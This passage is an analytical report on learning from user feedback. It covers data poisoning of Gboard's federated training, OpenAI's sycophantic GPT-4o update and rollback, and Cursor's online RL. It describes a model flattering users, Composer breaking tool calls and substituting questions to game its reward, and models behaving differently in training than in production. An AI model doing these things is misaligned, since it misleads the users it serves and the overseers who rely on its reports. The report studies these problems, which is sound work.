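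On average, fewer than one of those 420 phones would take part in each round. Suppose each phone sends the largest allowed update in the same direction whenever it takes part, and honest users' updates do not oppose it. Over the Spanish model's 1,900 training rounds, the sum of these phones' updates would be about four times as large as the accumulated noise, even if every round added fresh noise. The noise would therefore not hide their effect on the model, though that effect might not change any suggestions.

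Attackers may not need real phones either. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) compares the cost of hacking devices with the cost of creating fake ones, in a simulation with about 3,400 clients and a limit on update size. Adding 179 fake clients cost $179 and lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. Hacking 170 real clients lowered accuracy by 3 points but cost $17,000. At those prices, an attacker who wanted 1% of the phones available for Portuguese in Portugal would pay about $8,300 for fakes or $830,000 for hacked phones.

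Using fake devices, the cheaper option, works only if the server accepts them as real phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume it won't, and argue that a company unable to keep out millions of fake accounts should fix that before it uses federated learning. Gboard's older system required each phone to send a token that Google could use to check for botnets, networks of devices under an attacker's control. Google has published detailed privacy figures for Gboard, but its papers on the keyboard's privacy do not report how many fake devices get past this check or how well the models resist a coordinated group.

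## The GPT-4o rollback and user ratings as a reward

A shared model can also go wrong when nobody is attacking it. In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, after training it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version was so sycophantic (it agreed with or flattered users at the expense of accuracy or their interests) that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI published two accounts of what happened. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) added details from New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

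### From release to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on 24 April and finished the next day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that Altman had already admitted the model "glazes too much", slang for flattering people, and promised a fix.

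Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When somebody mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea "has potential". More worryingly, OpenAI said the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. According to OpenAI's first statement on the case, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If one in 10,000 of them received a harmful reply, that would be 50,000 people.

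OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday 27 April that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a developer places at the start of every conversation. This was quick because it left the weights alone, but that also limited its effect. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive cited by The Decoder, argued that a prompt can't simply switch off flattery that training has built into the weights. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) likewise reported later that system prompts affect a model's answers less than further training does.

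On Monday 28 April, OpenAI began replacing the new model with an earlier checkpoint. The full rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. Altman said on Tuesday that free users were back on the old version and that paying users would follow later that day.

The restored version had problems too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's staff called the withdrawn model HH and the restored one, from late March, GG. Altman had described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic, which included GG. OpenAI still chose GG because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Restoring a checkpoint brings back all of its behaviour, good and bad, so a developer who wants the newer model's mathematical ability with the older model's conversational style has to do more training.

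### OpenAI's explanation

To update GPT-4o, OpenAI trained a base model to imitate good answers and then used reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These signals measured whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, whether it followed the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave), and whether users liked it. Engineers often tested many small changes to this process separately before combining them in one model.

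The April update combined changes to memory, fresher data and a new way of using feedback, including a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably made the shift larger. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams examined HH and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

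OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and said only that each change "may have" played a part. It didn't release HH's weights or say what the primary reward measured or how much each signal counted, so outsiders can't retrain the model without the user ratings to see whether the flattery disappears.

The new signal may not have been the whole cause. The earlier version, GG, was already too flattering, and OpenAI released it about a month before the update that introduced the signal. The company's first statement describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a normal part of how it teaches its models, so earlier versions may have learned from them in some other way. Some of the sycophancy would also not come from pooled learning. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's stored notes about a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that they did so broadly.

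### How two small changes can add up

An example with invented numbers shows how changes that pass separate tests can fail together. A user asks what is wrong with a weak business plan. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.4 with users. A flattering reply scores 0.5 on the primary reward and 0.9 with users. If w is the weight on users' approval, each reply's total is

total reward = (1 − w) × primary score + w × user score

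The flattering reply wins once w is above 0.375. Suppose w starts at 0 and two teams each make a change that raises it by 0.2. One team adds a reward for thumbs-up ratings, and the other adds training data that happens to favour flattering answers.

| Changes made | w | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Either one | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Both | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

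Each team tests its own change and finds that the candid reply still wins. With both changes in place, the flattering reply wins.

In practice, the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model makes the shift more gradual. In the standard theory, training multiplies the odds of one reply over another by e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in their total rewards and β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.05 and the model starts out equally likely to write either reply, it ends up flattering the user about 0.2% of the time with neither change, 6% with one and 60% with both. So neither change was harmless alone. A test that counted flattering replies would have detected the rise to 6%, but a test of average quality could easily have missed it.

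Meta has published figures for this kind of trade-off. In Han and colleagues' experiment with heart emojis, giving hearts a weight of 0.1 lowered the model's helpfulness score by 4%. Raising the weight to 0.3 roughly tripled the gain in hearts but increased the loss of helpfulness to 16%. The replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and contained about half as many follow-up questions. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where people may be especially open to flattery.

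Han and colleagues suggest another way to combine the scores, counting approval only when a reply is already helpful enough. In the business-plan example, a minimum primary score of 0.7 would rule out the flattering reply no matter how much weight users' approval had. They left this method for future work, so it is unclear how well it would perform in a real product.

### Why the release checks missed it

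OpenAI's tests before releasing the update included automated evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. None of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy, even though its Model Spec told models to avoid it. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

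The OpenAI safety evaluations that could block a release mostly tested for direct harm by a malicious user, such as someone asking for help with a crime. A person who shares a bad plan and gets praised for it isn't malicious, so these tests were unlikely to catch this behavior. OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health. It tested for hallucination and deception too, but mainly to track progress rather than to block a launch.

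Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check", and some said it felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, this testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a clearer warning from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to praise the user extravagantly. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The two accounts are hard to reconcile fully, but in both, staff noticed something wrong before the launch.

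The last check was an A/B test, in which OpenAI compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and usage. OpenAI had trained the model to earn users' approval and then judged it by that same approval, a flaw that more participants would not have fixed. A rise in thumbs-up ratings showed that the training had worked, but not that the answers had become more useful.

The A/B test also influenced which model OpenAI released. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that engineers made many versions of the update and tested the few with the best intelligence and safety scores on users. One version, HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back each day. If the tested versions are about equally capable but differ in how much they flatter, this procedure tends to pick the most flattering one, even if nobody trains on ratings.

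In its first statement, OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. This may not be enough, because people also came back more often to the version that flattered them. But the test covered only a limited period, and some of those users might have tired of the praise later.

The people who complained on social media weren't a random sample of users either. OpenAI's two accounts include no figures for how ordinary users rated HH after the launch, so most of them may have liked it. That wouldn't have made the release good, because users can like a response that gives them bad advice.

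### The decision to launch

OpenAI decided to launch a GPT-4o update that had good test results, even though some testers had a bad feeling about it. The company later called this decision "the wrong call".

The good results were weaker evidence than they seemed. A flattering model can do as well at mathematics as a candid one, so the capability scores were almost irrelevant to the testers' complaint. Users' approval would be high whether the model had become more helpful or more flattering, and only the testers' remarks could help distinguish the two explanations.

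This is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had disliked earlier updates that turned out fine, and a company that stopped every release over a vague complaint would release very little. But OpenAI could have followed up the complaint with a specific test, such as showing the model the same weak business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and checking whether its assessment changed.

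### Honest approval and periodic retraining

OpenAI produced the GPT-4o update through periodic retraining, though people sometimes describe it as a chatbot that learned from its users as they talked to it. OpenAI had collected the ratings before the release. Praise and criticism over the weekend did not change the model's weights, so restoring the earlier version reliably removed whatever the updated one had learned.

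OpenAI's accounts don't mention any feedback poisoning. Its explanation requires only that honest users rate a pleasant answer slightly higher than a candid one. If flattery raised the chance of a thumbs-up by two percentage points, nobody would notice in a single conversation. But small preferences that most users share add up in any pooled update, so a reward model trained on millions of ratings can learn this one. Reinforcement learning then favours flattery in every conversation where the reward model predicts that it will please.

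Filtering out bad contributors would not have helped much, because the problem was the majority's ratings. A strict filter might even have removed the users who gave flattering answers a thumbs-down. The problem could arise without any user having unusual tastes or bad intentions. Researchers have used simulated users to study a related risk, that a model learns to manipulate only the few people who are susceptible to it.

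### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI announced several changes to how it would release models:

- It would treat problems of behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the A/B test looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy to the release process and improve its other evaluations and A/B tests.
- It would give more weight to the judgement of staff who try out a model.
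- It would sometimes let volunteers test a model and comment on it before release.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

In its first statement, OpenAI also promised users more control, including a choice of personalities, and said it was exploring ways to get "broader, democratic feedback" on ChatGPT's default behaviour.

The promise to announce updates is the easiest for outsiders to check. OpenAI did not properly announce HH's changes in advance because it expected them to be subtle. By contrast, The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026) covers a public announcement of an update that Altman called "not a huge change". OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list model changes by date. The entry for 7 October 2026, which introduced GPT-6 in ordinary chats, describes new features and who gets them but doesn't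 mention sycophancy or any other known weakness in the model's behaviour.

It is harder to tell whether testers now have more power to stop a launch. To show that they do, OpenAI would have to publish cases in which it delayed or abandoned a model that users liked in an A/B test.

### Sycophancy since the rollback

OpenAI trained GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, to be less sycophantic. It scored the model's replies to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test messages, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040 (lower is better). In early A/B tests, the fast model gave sycophantic replies 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

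These are large improvements, and the live figures matter most because they come from real conversations. But OpenAI doesn't report how common sycophantic replies were to begin with, or whether the final tests used a different grader from the one that supplied the reward. If they used the same one, the model may have learned partly to avoid what that grader detects, much as BlenderBot 3's scores rose on the reward model that had labelled its training data. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, an outside commentary, welcomes the decline in obvious flattery but argues that training against it could eventually produce a subtler kind that users don't notice.

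Two results from October 2025 concern a related problem, how models respond to users' mental health problems, though neither measures ordinary flattery. In an independent test, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, said GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but couldn't pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* described work with more than 170 mental health experts that cut undesirable replies in mental health conversations by 65% to 80%.

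OpenAI continued to learn from users' preferences after the rollback. GPT-5 included a router, which chooses the model that answers each message, and OpenAI trained it continuously on signals such as which responses people preferred and when they switched models. Users also pressed OpenAI to make GPT-5 friendlier, since many found it cold. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's announcement of a warmer version that would say things like "Good question". OpenAI said its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, but the thread opens with a developer complaining that "Great question!" was now appearing where it hadn't before.

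Business goals added to this pressure. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, according to employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI says it wants "healthy engagement" and looks at whether people return as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

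A Stanford study published in *Science* in March 2026 gives a reason to distrust that measure. According to Lee's *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (2026), the researchers gave 11 models from several companies real requests for personal advice and compared their answers with people's. People approved of the user's actions 39% of the time, and the models did so 49 percentage points more often on average. The models also took the writer's side 51% of the time on about 2,000 stories in which most Reddit commenters had blamed the writer.

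The study also included experiments with 2,405 people. After one conversation with a flattering AI, participants felt surer that they were right and were less willing to apologise or reconcile. They also trusted that AI more and wanted to use it again. This is good evidence that ratings and return visits can reward flattery that harms people's relationships. But it doesn't show that user ratings made the 11 models sycophantic, because companies train their models differently and paid annotators may like flattery too.

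OpenAI was still working on the problem in 2026. It released a new default model, GPT-5.5 Instant, on 5 May, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). By then ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, heise online's *OpenAI improves the ChatGPT that almost everyone uses* reports. Four weeks after the release, OpenAI replaced the model with a revised version that Michelle Pokras, one of its research leads, said was less sycophantic. The announcement, quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality*, contained no figures. The evidence in TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* is mixed and not strong, since some users found ChatGPT as sycophantic as ever, while the journalist's own five tests suggested otherwise.

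### Another reward with side effects

Badly designed rewards remained a problem even when user ratings were not the cause. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1, ChatGPT began to mention goblins much more often. The company traced this to a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, which makes them nearly 80 times as common there as in other responses. Training then spread the goblin mentions to the rest of ChatGPT.

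OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data. But OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that the next model, GPT-5.5, had started training before anyone found the cause. When employees noticed the habit in the company's coding tool, OpenAI added a prompt instruction to suppress it, the same kind of stopgap it had used for HH. The goblin habit did little harm, but a reward for one optional style had changed how the shared model answered people who never chose that style.

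### New ways to use feedback and test models

OpenAI also uses people's reactions in a way that doesn't reward the model for pleasing them. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method in which AI judges look for conversations where the user's mood gets worse, then work out whether ChatGPT did something wrong. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec. The researchers explicitly avoid treating good moods as a goal, which removes the incentive to flatter. However, the method is poorly suited to finding sycophancy, because users are unlikely to become upset when told that their plan is brilliant.

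In June 2026, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* described a new check that doesn't depend on users' approval. Software takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write another. Automated graders then look for bad behaviour in the new replies. OpenAI tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations and predicted how often its models would show 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour after release. The typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, though the worst errors were around tenfold.

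A check like this, with a grader for sycophancy, could have measured HH's flattery before any user saw it. OpenAI's announcement doesn't say whether sycophancy is one of the 20 behaviours. The method simulates only one reply per conversation, so it can't measure harm that builds up over weeks of use.

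## Retraining every few hours on production use

OpenAI updated GPT-4o about every two or three months, while Cursor has retrained its coding models within hours of seeing how users reacted to them. It has done this with Tab, which suggests the next edit while a programmer types, and with Composer, an agent that carries out whole requests by reading files, running commands and changing code. Nearly everything outsiders know about the process comes from Cursor.

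### Tab and when to show a suggestion

Cursor Tab runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, and it handles more than 400 million requests a day. If it shows a suggestion, the programmer can press the Tab key to accept it or keep typing. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) explains how Cursor trains Tab on these reactions.

A wrong suggestion is distracting, and sometimes even a perfect model couldn't know what the programmer will do next. Tab therefore has to learn when to show nothing. GitHub's Copilot, an earlier coding assistant, used a separate small model for this in 2022. It scored each situation on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor changed Tab's own weights instead, using reinforcement learning.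 In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.15, and a suggestion with a 10% chance has one of −0.15. Training therefore favours showing a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is at least 25%. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on jumps to other places in the code.

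The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. This implies that users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the improvement was mostly fewer interruptions. For example, if the old model showed 100 suggestions and users accepted 30, the new model would show 79 and users would again accept about 30, so rejections would fall from 70 to about 49. Cursor didn't publish the original acceptance rate or measure whether people finished their work sooner.

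### Why the data must be fresh

Tab's training method, called a policy gradient, changes the weights in the direction

average of (reward × direction that makes the action more likely)

where an action is a suggestion or the choice to show nothing. The formula is correct only if the average covers actions in the proportions in which the current model takes them. Suppose the old model made a certain suggestion half the time in some situation, and the new model makes it a tenth of the time. The old records then give that suggestion five times too much influence.

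After each update, Cursor has to release the new checkpoint and see how users react to it. For Tab, releasing a checkpoint and collecting data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The method also needs some randomness in the model's output, because if Tab never showed a certain kind of suggestion, Cursor would never find out whether users wanted it.

Each update needs a lot of data, because individual reactions are poor evidence. A programmer may delete good code after a change of plan, or keep bad code without reading it. Averaging reduces this noise, but a batch has to be 100 times larger to cut it to a tenth. Large batches take time to collect, and fresh data has to come from a single recent checkpoint, so only a very heavily used product can collect a large, fresh batch within a few hours.

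### Composer's five-hour cycle

Jackson and colleagues described the same approach for Composer in March 2026, under the name "real-time RL". Each cycle has five steps:

1. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint, and Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions.
2. Cursor converts the responses into reward signals. Most feedback arrives within an hour of an edit.
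3. Training software calculates how to change all the model's weights and makes the changes.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests to check that nothing has become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint to users.

The cycle takes about five hours. This retraining supplements a much larger amount of training in simulated coding environments, which can never match real use exactly. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano explains that the model can sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one and behaves differently in training than in production. Training on real use avoids this problem.

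One of the tests in the fourth step is CursorBench, which consists of tasks from Cursor engineers' coding sessions. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the median task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public tests, and the instructions are shorter and vaguer. In July 2026, Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* disclosed that an earlier snapshot of the company's code had accidentally ended up in that model's training data and given it an advantage on CursorBench. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* had said that using private sessions completely avoids the risk of a model seeing the tasks in training.

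Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in a live A/B test. With real-time RL, the agent's edits persisted in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the model responded 10.3% faster. Cursor has separately described a measure called Keep Rate, the share of an agent's proposed changes that remain in the user's code after fixed periods.

Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes, margins of error or starting rates, so it is hard to judge the size of these gains. If 10% of messages had been dissatisfied follow-ups, for example, a 3.13% fall would take the share to about 9.7%. Each group would need roughly 73,000 independent messages for a difference that small to be twice its standard error, and Cursor could easily collect that many. A bigger weakness is that the A/B test measured the same kinds of reaction that Cursor uses as rewards. OpenAI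 made a similar mistake when it trained a model on users' approval and then judged it by that approval. Code that users keep is better evidence than a thumbs-up, though, because they have to deal with any problems in it.

### Broken tool calls

Composer's training twice produced behaviour that raised the reward without helping users. The first case involved tool calls, the commands a model issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, so Composer began to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

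Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of completing a difficult task. Attempting the task earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average. A broken call earns 0 because the example drops out of the training data, so it scores better than an attempt whenever the chance of success is below half.

Reinforcement learning can produce the broken calls without any plan, although Jackson and colleagues describe them as deliberate. Each failure after a valid call makes valid calls slightly less likely on similar tasks. Because the probabilities of all the options add up to 100%, broken calls become more likely. They never appear in the training data, so training doesn't lower their probability again.

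Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls and counting them as negative examples. In the example above, if a broken call earns −1, an honest attempt, at −0.6, is again the better choice.

### Questions in place of edits

In the second case, part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. On risky tasks, it began asking the user a clarifying question instead of editing.

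If an edit earns 1 when the user keeps it and −1 when the user rejects it, an edit with a 40% chance of being kept is worth −0.2 on average, while asking a question earns 0. Cursor does want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. Tab's reward has the same structure, since showing nothing also earns 0, but Tab shows a suggestion once it is likely enough to succeed. Jackson and colleagues write that a quirk in Composer's reward meant the incentive to avoid edits never reversed, and that the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if nobody had intervened.

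They don't explain the quirk. It would arise, for example, if the reward scored each edit against the average of recent edits. Below-average edits would lose points, so the model would replace them with questions. That would raise the average of the remaining edits, leaving some previously acceptable ones below it, and the process would repeat until few edits were left.

Cursor noticed the problem because it was monitoring how often Composer edited code, and it changed the reward until the rate stabilised. It hasn't published the change. One possible fix is to give each question Composer asks the score of the edit that eventually follows it, so that asking is rewarded only when the answer leads to a better edit.

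### Whether users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in production than in simulation, because every part of the system that records and scores behaviour can have a weakness. They also think it is harder to get away with in production, provided the reward captures what users want. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but people who are trying to get work done are "less forgiving", so each attempt at cheating amounts to a bug report.

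The condition that the reward captures what users want assumes away most of the problem, because reward hacking happens when it doesn't. In Cursor's two examples, users probably disliked the broken tool calls and needless questions, but the reward ignored those cases, so their annoyance didn't count against the model. Cursor found the needless questions by watching the rate of edits, and it doesn't say how it found the broken tool calls.

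The argument is strongest when bad code fails quickly and visibly. If Composer deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug behind it, a simulation that only counts failing tests might reward the deletion. A real user would open the program, see the bug and complain or undo the edit. Simulated scores can also miss things that users notice at once. *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* (Baronio, Pan and colleagues, 2026), from the coding company Cognition, reports that a new checkpoint scored 11% higher than its predecessor on a public coding test but tended to overthink and check its own work excessively.

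Hidden security flaws are much harder for users to catch and reject. Code that skips a security check usually runs normally, and may be shorter and easier to read than safe code. Suppose users keep 90% of safe edits and would keep 92% of insecure ones, but discover the flaw in 1% of the insecure edits before Cursor measures what remains. Users still keep about 91% of the insecure edits, so training slightly reinforces them over safe ones. This can happen without any malicious users, unlike the experiment in which a poisoner used ratings to teach a small model to write insecure code.

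Training on users' reactions can also reward flattery. A programmer whose design has a serious flaw may be happier with an agent that builds it without comment than with one that objects, and may send fewer dissatisfied messages. An agent that confidently announces success can also avoid complaints if the user doesn't check, as with the simulated customers who thanked an assistant for tasks it had failed. The GPT-4o update shows that users as a group can prefer a model that serves them worse.

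Users may also become less able to catch mistakes as agents take on longer tasks. Cursor expects feedback on these tasks to be less frequent but clearer, because the user judges a finished result instead of a single edit. That is plausible when the result either works or doesn't, but it can also contain far more code than users want to read. Smith (2026), in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, says verification is becoming the biggest bottleneck in software development with AI.

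Developers can also catch cheating in simulations. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes exercises in which the company removed a feature from a program and had the model rebuild it. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file and used it to work out what a deleted function had looked like. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor found these shortcuts with automated monitoring agents rather than through user reports. Such tools could also look for security flaws in production, which users are unlikely to report.

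### The case for learning without end

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position* that models like Tab should never stop learning. Their argument applies to "measurable" deployments, in which a system still receives a reward signal after release but lacks the capacity and resources to find a perfect strategy. No fixed version of such a system is the best possible one, and the reward shows where it falls short. A system that keeps learning from the reward should therefore outperform one that stops.

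They also list four ways the world changes after release. The system's own actions change it, as when a recommendation system alters people's tastes. Outside conditions change, the developers' goals change, and situations come up that never appeared in training. With periodic retraining, performance follows a sawtooth pattern, declining until somebody notices and retrains the model.

Their case studies are Cursor's Tab and the ride-hailing company Lyft. In 2021 Lyft began matching drivers with passengers using a system that updated itself from the results of earlier matches. Each match moves a driver somewhere else, which changes the matches that are possible next. Lyft tested the system by alternating between it and the old one, and credited it with more than $30 million in extra revenue a year. This is good evidence for continual learning in a business that can count completed rides. The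 Tab figures are weaker evidence because Cursor compared a new model with an old one, and didn't test whether a model that kept learning did better than one that had learned for a while and then stopped.

Behdin and colleagues respond to the objection that periodic retraining already lets systems adapt. They agree that it can count as continual learning, but argue that people usually decide when and how to retrain, which limits the system to what those people know. They would prefer the system to make these decisions itself.

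Cursor's experience is a reason to be cautious about letting a system decide on its own updates. Engineers had to change the rewards to fix both of Composer's hacks. With the faulty reward still in place, such a system would have kept asking questions instead of making edits, while its measured performance improved.

Another objection is that the reward may be rare, late or misleading. Behdin and colleagues accept this and limit their claim to cases where a signal "exists and can be trusted". They give click-through rates, revenue and acceptance rates as examples of reliable feedback. These metrics reliably record what people did, but they don't always show whether it was good for them. If a recommendation system can change people's tastes, and it never stops learning, it can also raise its reward by making people easier to please.

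The most serious objection is about safety, since developers can test a fixed model thoroughly before release. Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed model becomes unsafe as the world changes, and they recommend constant monitoring and a fallback version. Fixed models do carry risks, but some problems take longer to find than a five-hour cycle allows. OpenAI needed about three days to conclude that its GPT-4o update was misbehaving, and a company on Cursor's schedule could have released 14 more checkpoints in that time. Small changes can also accumulate across releases, even if each release passes its tests.

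A system can also adapt without changing its weights. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes agents that keep lessons from deployment feedback in a separate store while the model stays frozen. Lessons gathered with one model helped another, and vice versa. A developer can read the store and delete a bad lesson, but removing a habit learned through training is far harder.

### Learning from text instead of scores

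Cursor has to turn every reaction into a number, which loses information. A score of −1 doesn't show which of an agent's 200 actions was the mistake, whereas an error message or a complaint often does. Several research systems from 2026 learn directly from such text.

Dong and colleagues at Microsoft Research call their method Online Experiential Learning. A model plays a game whose rules nobody has explained to it, and the game replies in words, for example that the player has hit a wall or fallen into a hole. The model then reads the records and writes down general lessons. Next comes a training step with two copies of the model. The teacher copy sees the lessons, and the student copy doesn't. The student writes a response, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards the teacher's by reducing

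s₁ × log(s₁ / t₁) + s₂ × log(s₂ / t₂) + …

where s₁ and t₁ are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to the first possible token. If the student gives two moves probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the total is 0.75. It falls to 0 when the two agree. The developer then releases the trained student to play more games, and the cycle repeats.

In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box onto a target, a model with 4 billion weights initially solved 7.5% of puzzles. It solved 18.2% with lessons in its context, and 21.4% after training on those lessons, even without them in its context. Training on the raw records instead raised the score only to 7.8%. In Frozen Lake, where the player crosses a grid with holes in it, a smaller model went from 7.3% to 31.1% using its own lessons, but only to 22.7% using lessons from a larger model. Dong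 and colleagues suggest that the larger model's strategies were beyond the smaller one's abilities. By the third round, the smaller model's responses were also about 30% shorter.

These relative gains are large, but they come from a three-by-three grid and a single-box puzzle. Unlike users, these games always give accurate feedback. The method has no reward to hack, but it also has no independent check on the lessons, so if the model drew a false lesson from a misleading complaint, training would build it into the weights. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying the broader idea to real agents by learning from whatever follows each action, whether a user's reply, a program's output or a change on the screen.

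*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) tested learning during use against an opponent that also adapts. A defender model with 8 billion weights had to obey complicated rules while an attacker model tried to talk it into breaking them. Before any learning, the attacker cut the defender's compliance from 54.3% to 27.2%. The defender then worked through 100 scenarios in five groups of 20, while software trained an adapter on its recent attempts and loaded each new version into the running system.

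CLaaS still uses some numerical rewards, because a program scores each reply on whether it followed the rules. In the table, PPO and REINFORCE++ are standard reinforcement learning methods that use these scores. Self-distillation uses both these scores and feedback in words, with a teacher and a student as in Dong and colleagues' method.

| Method | Compliance on later, unseen groups | Loss on earlier groups | Final compliance on all groups |
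|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | not reported | not reported | 27.2% |
| Examples in the context | 28.3% | 8.9 points | 24.1% |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0% | 8.3 points | 43.9% |
| PPO | 37.6% | 5.4 points | 49.0% |
| Self-distillation | 61.2% | 4.2 points | 75.2% |

The final score of 75.2% includes scenarios the model had trained on, so the 61.2% on unseen groups better measures how well its learning generalized. Even 61.2% is more than twice the score from putting examples in the context. The test used one small model and one kind of task, and Fallah and colleagues tuned each method's settings by hand.

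CLaaS also examined how old the training data can be. Cursor can discard old records because it collects billions of tokens per cycle, but CLaaS had only 100 scenarios and needed to use each attempt repeatedly. It corrects for age by multiplying an example's influence by the ratio of the current model's probability of writing that text to the older model's. If the older model wrote something half the time and the current one would write it a tenth of the time, the ratio is 0.2. Under REINFORCE++, results improved as CLaaS kept attempts longer, up to 25 updates, but training collapsed at 50. Self-distillation still worked at 50.

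Training models from hints creates new problems on long tasks. AI Engineer's *Scaling up Continual Learning* (2026) reports a talk by Ronak Malde, whose company, Trajectory, trains agents on records of real use. Training became unstable with a model of 120 billion weights and tasks of 50 to 100 tool calls. The teacher model kept correcting a student model that had taken a different approach, and the student learned to fill its reasoning with words such as "wait" and "but".

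Malde also described hint leakage, a problem closely related to reward hacking. In one example, the hint for a mathematics problem included the answer, 000, and the model learned to start from it and work backwards. One remedy is to have another model rewrite the hints. If a user can't log in because a security token has expired, the rewritten hint is to check the logs, with no mention of the cause. Malde said that with such fixes the model beat ordinary reinforcement learning on a test of long office tasks, but gave no scores. Trajectory's customers supply data continuously, but the company still trains in offline batches and then uploads the new model. Malde called this "pseudo-continual" learning and said a complete solution was still far off.

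### Cursor since March 2026

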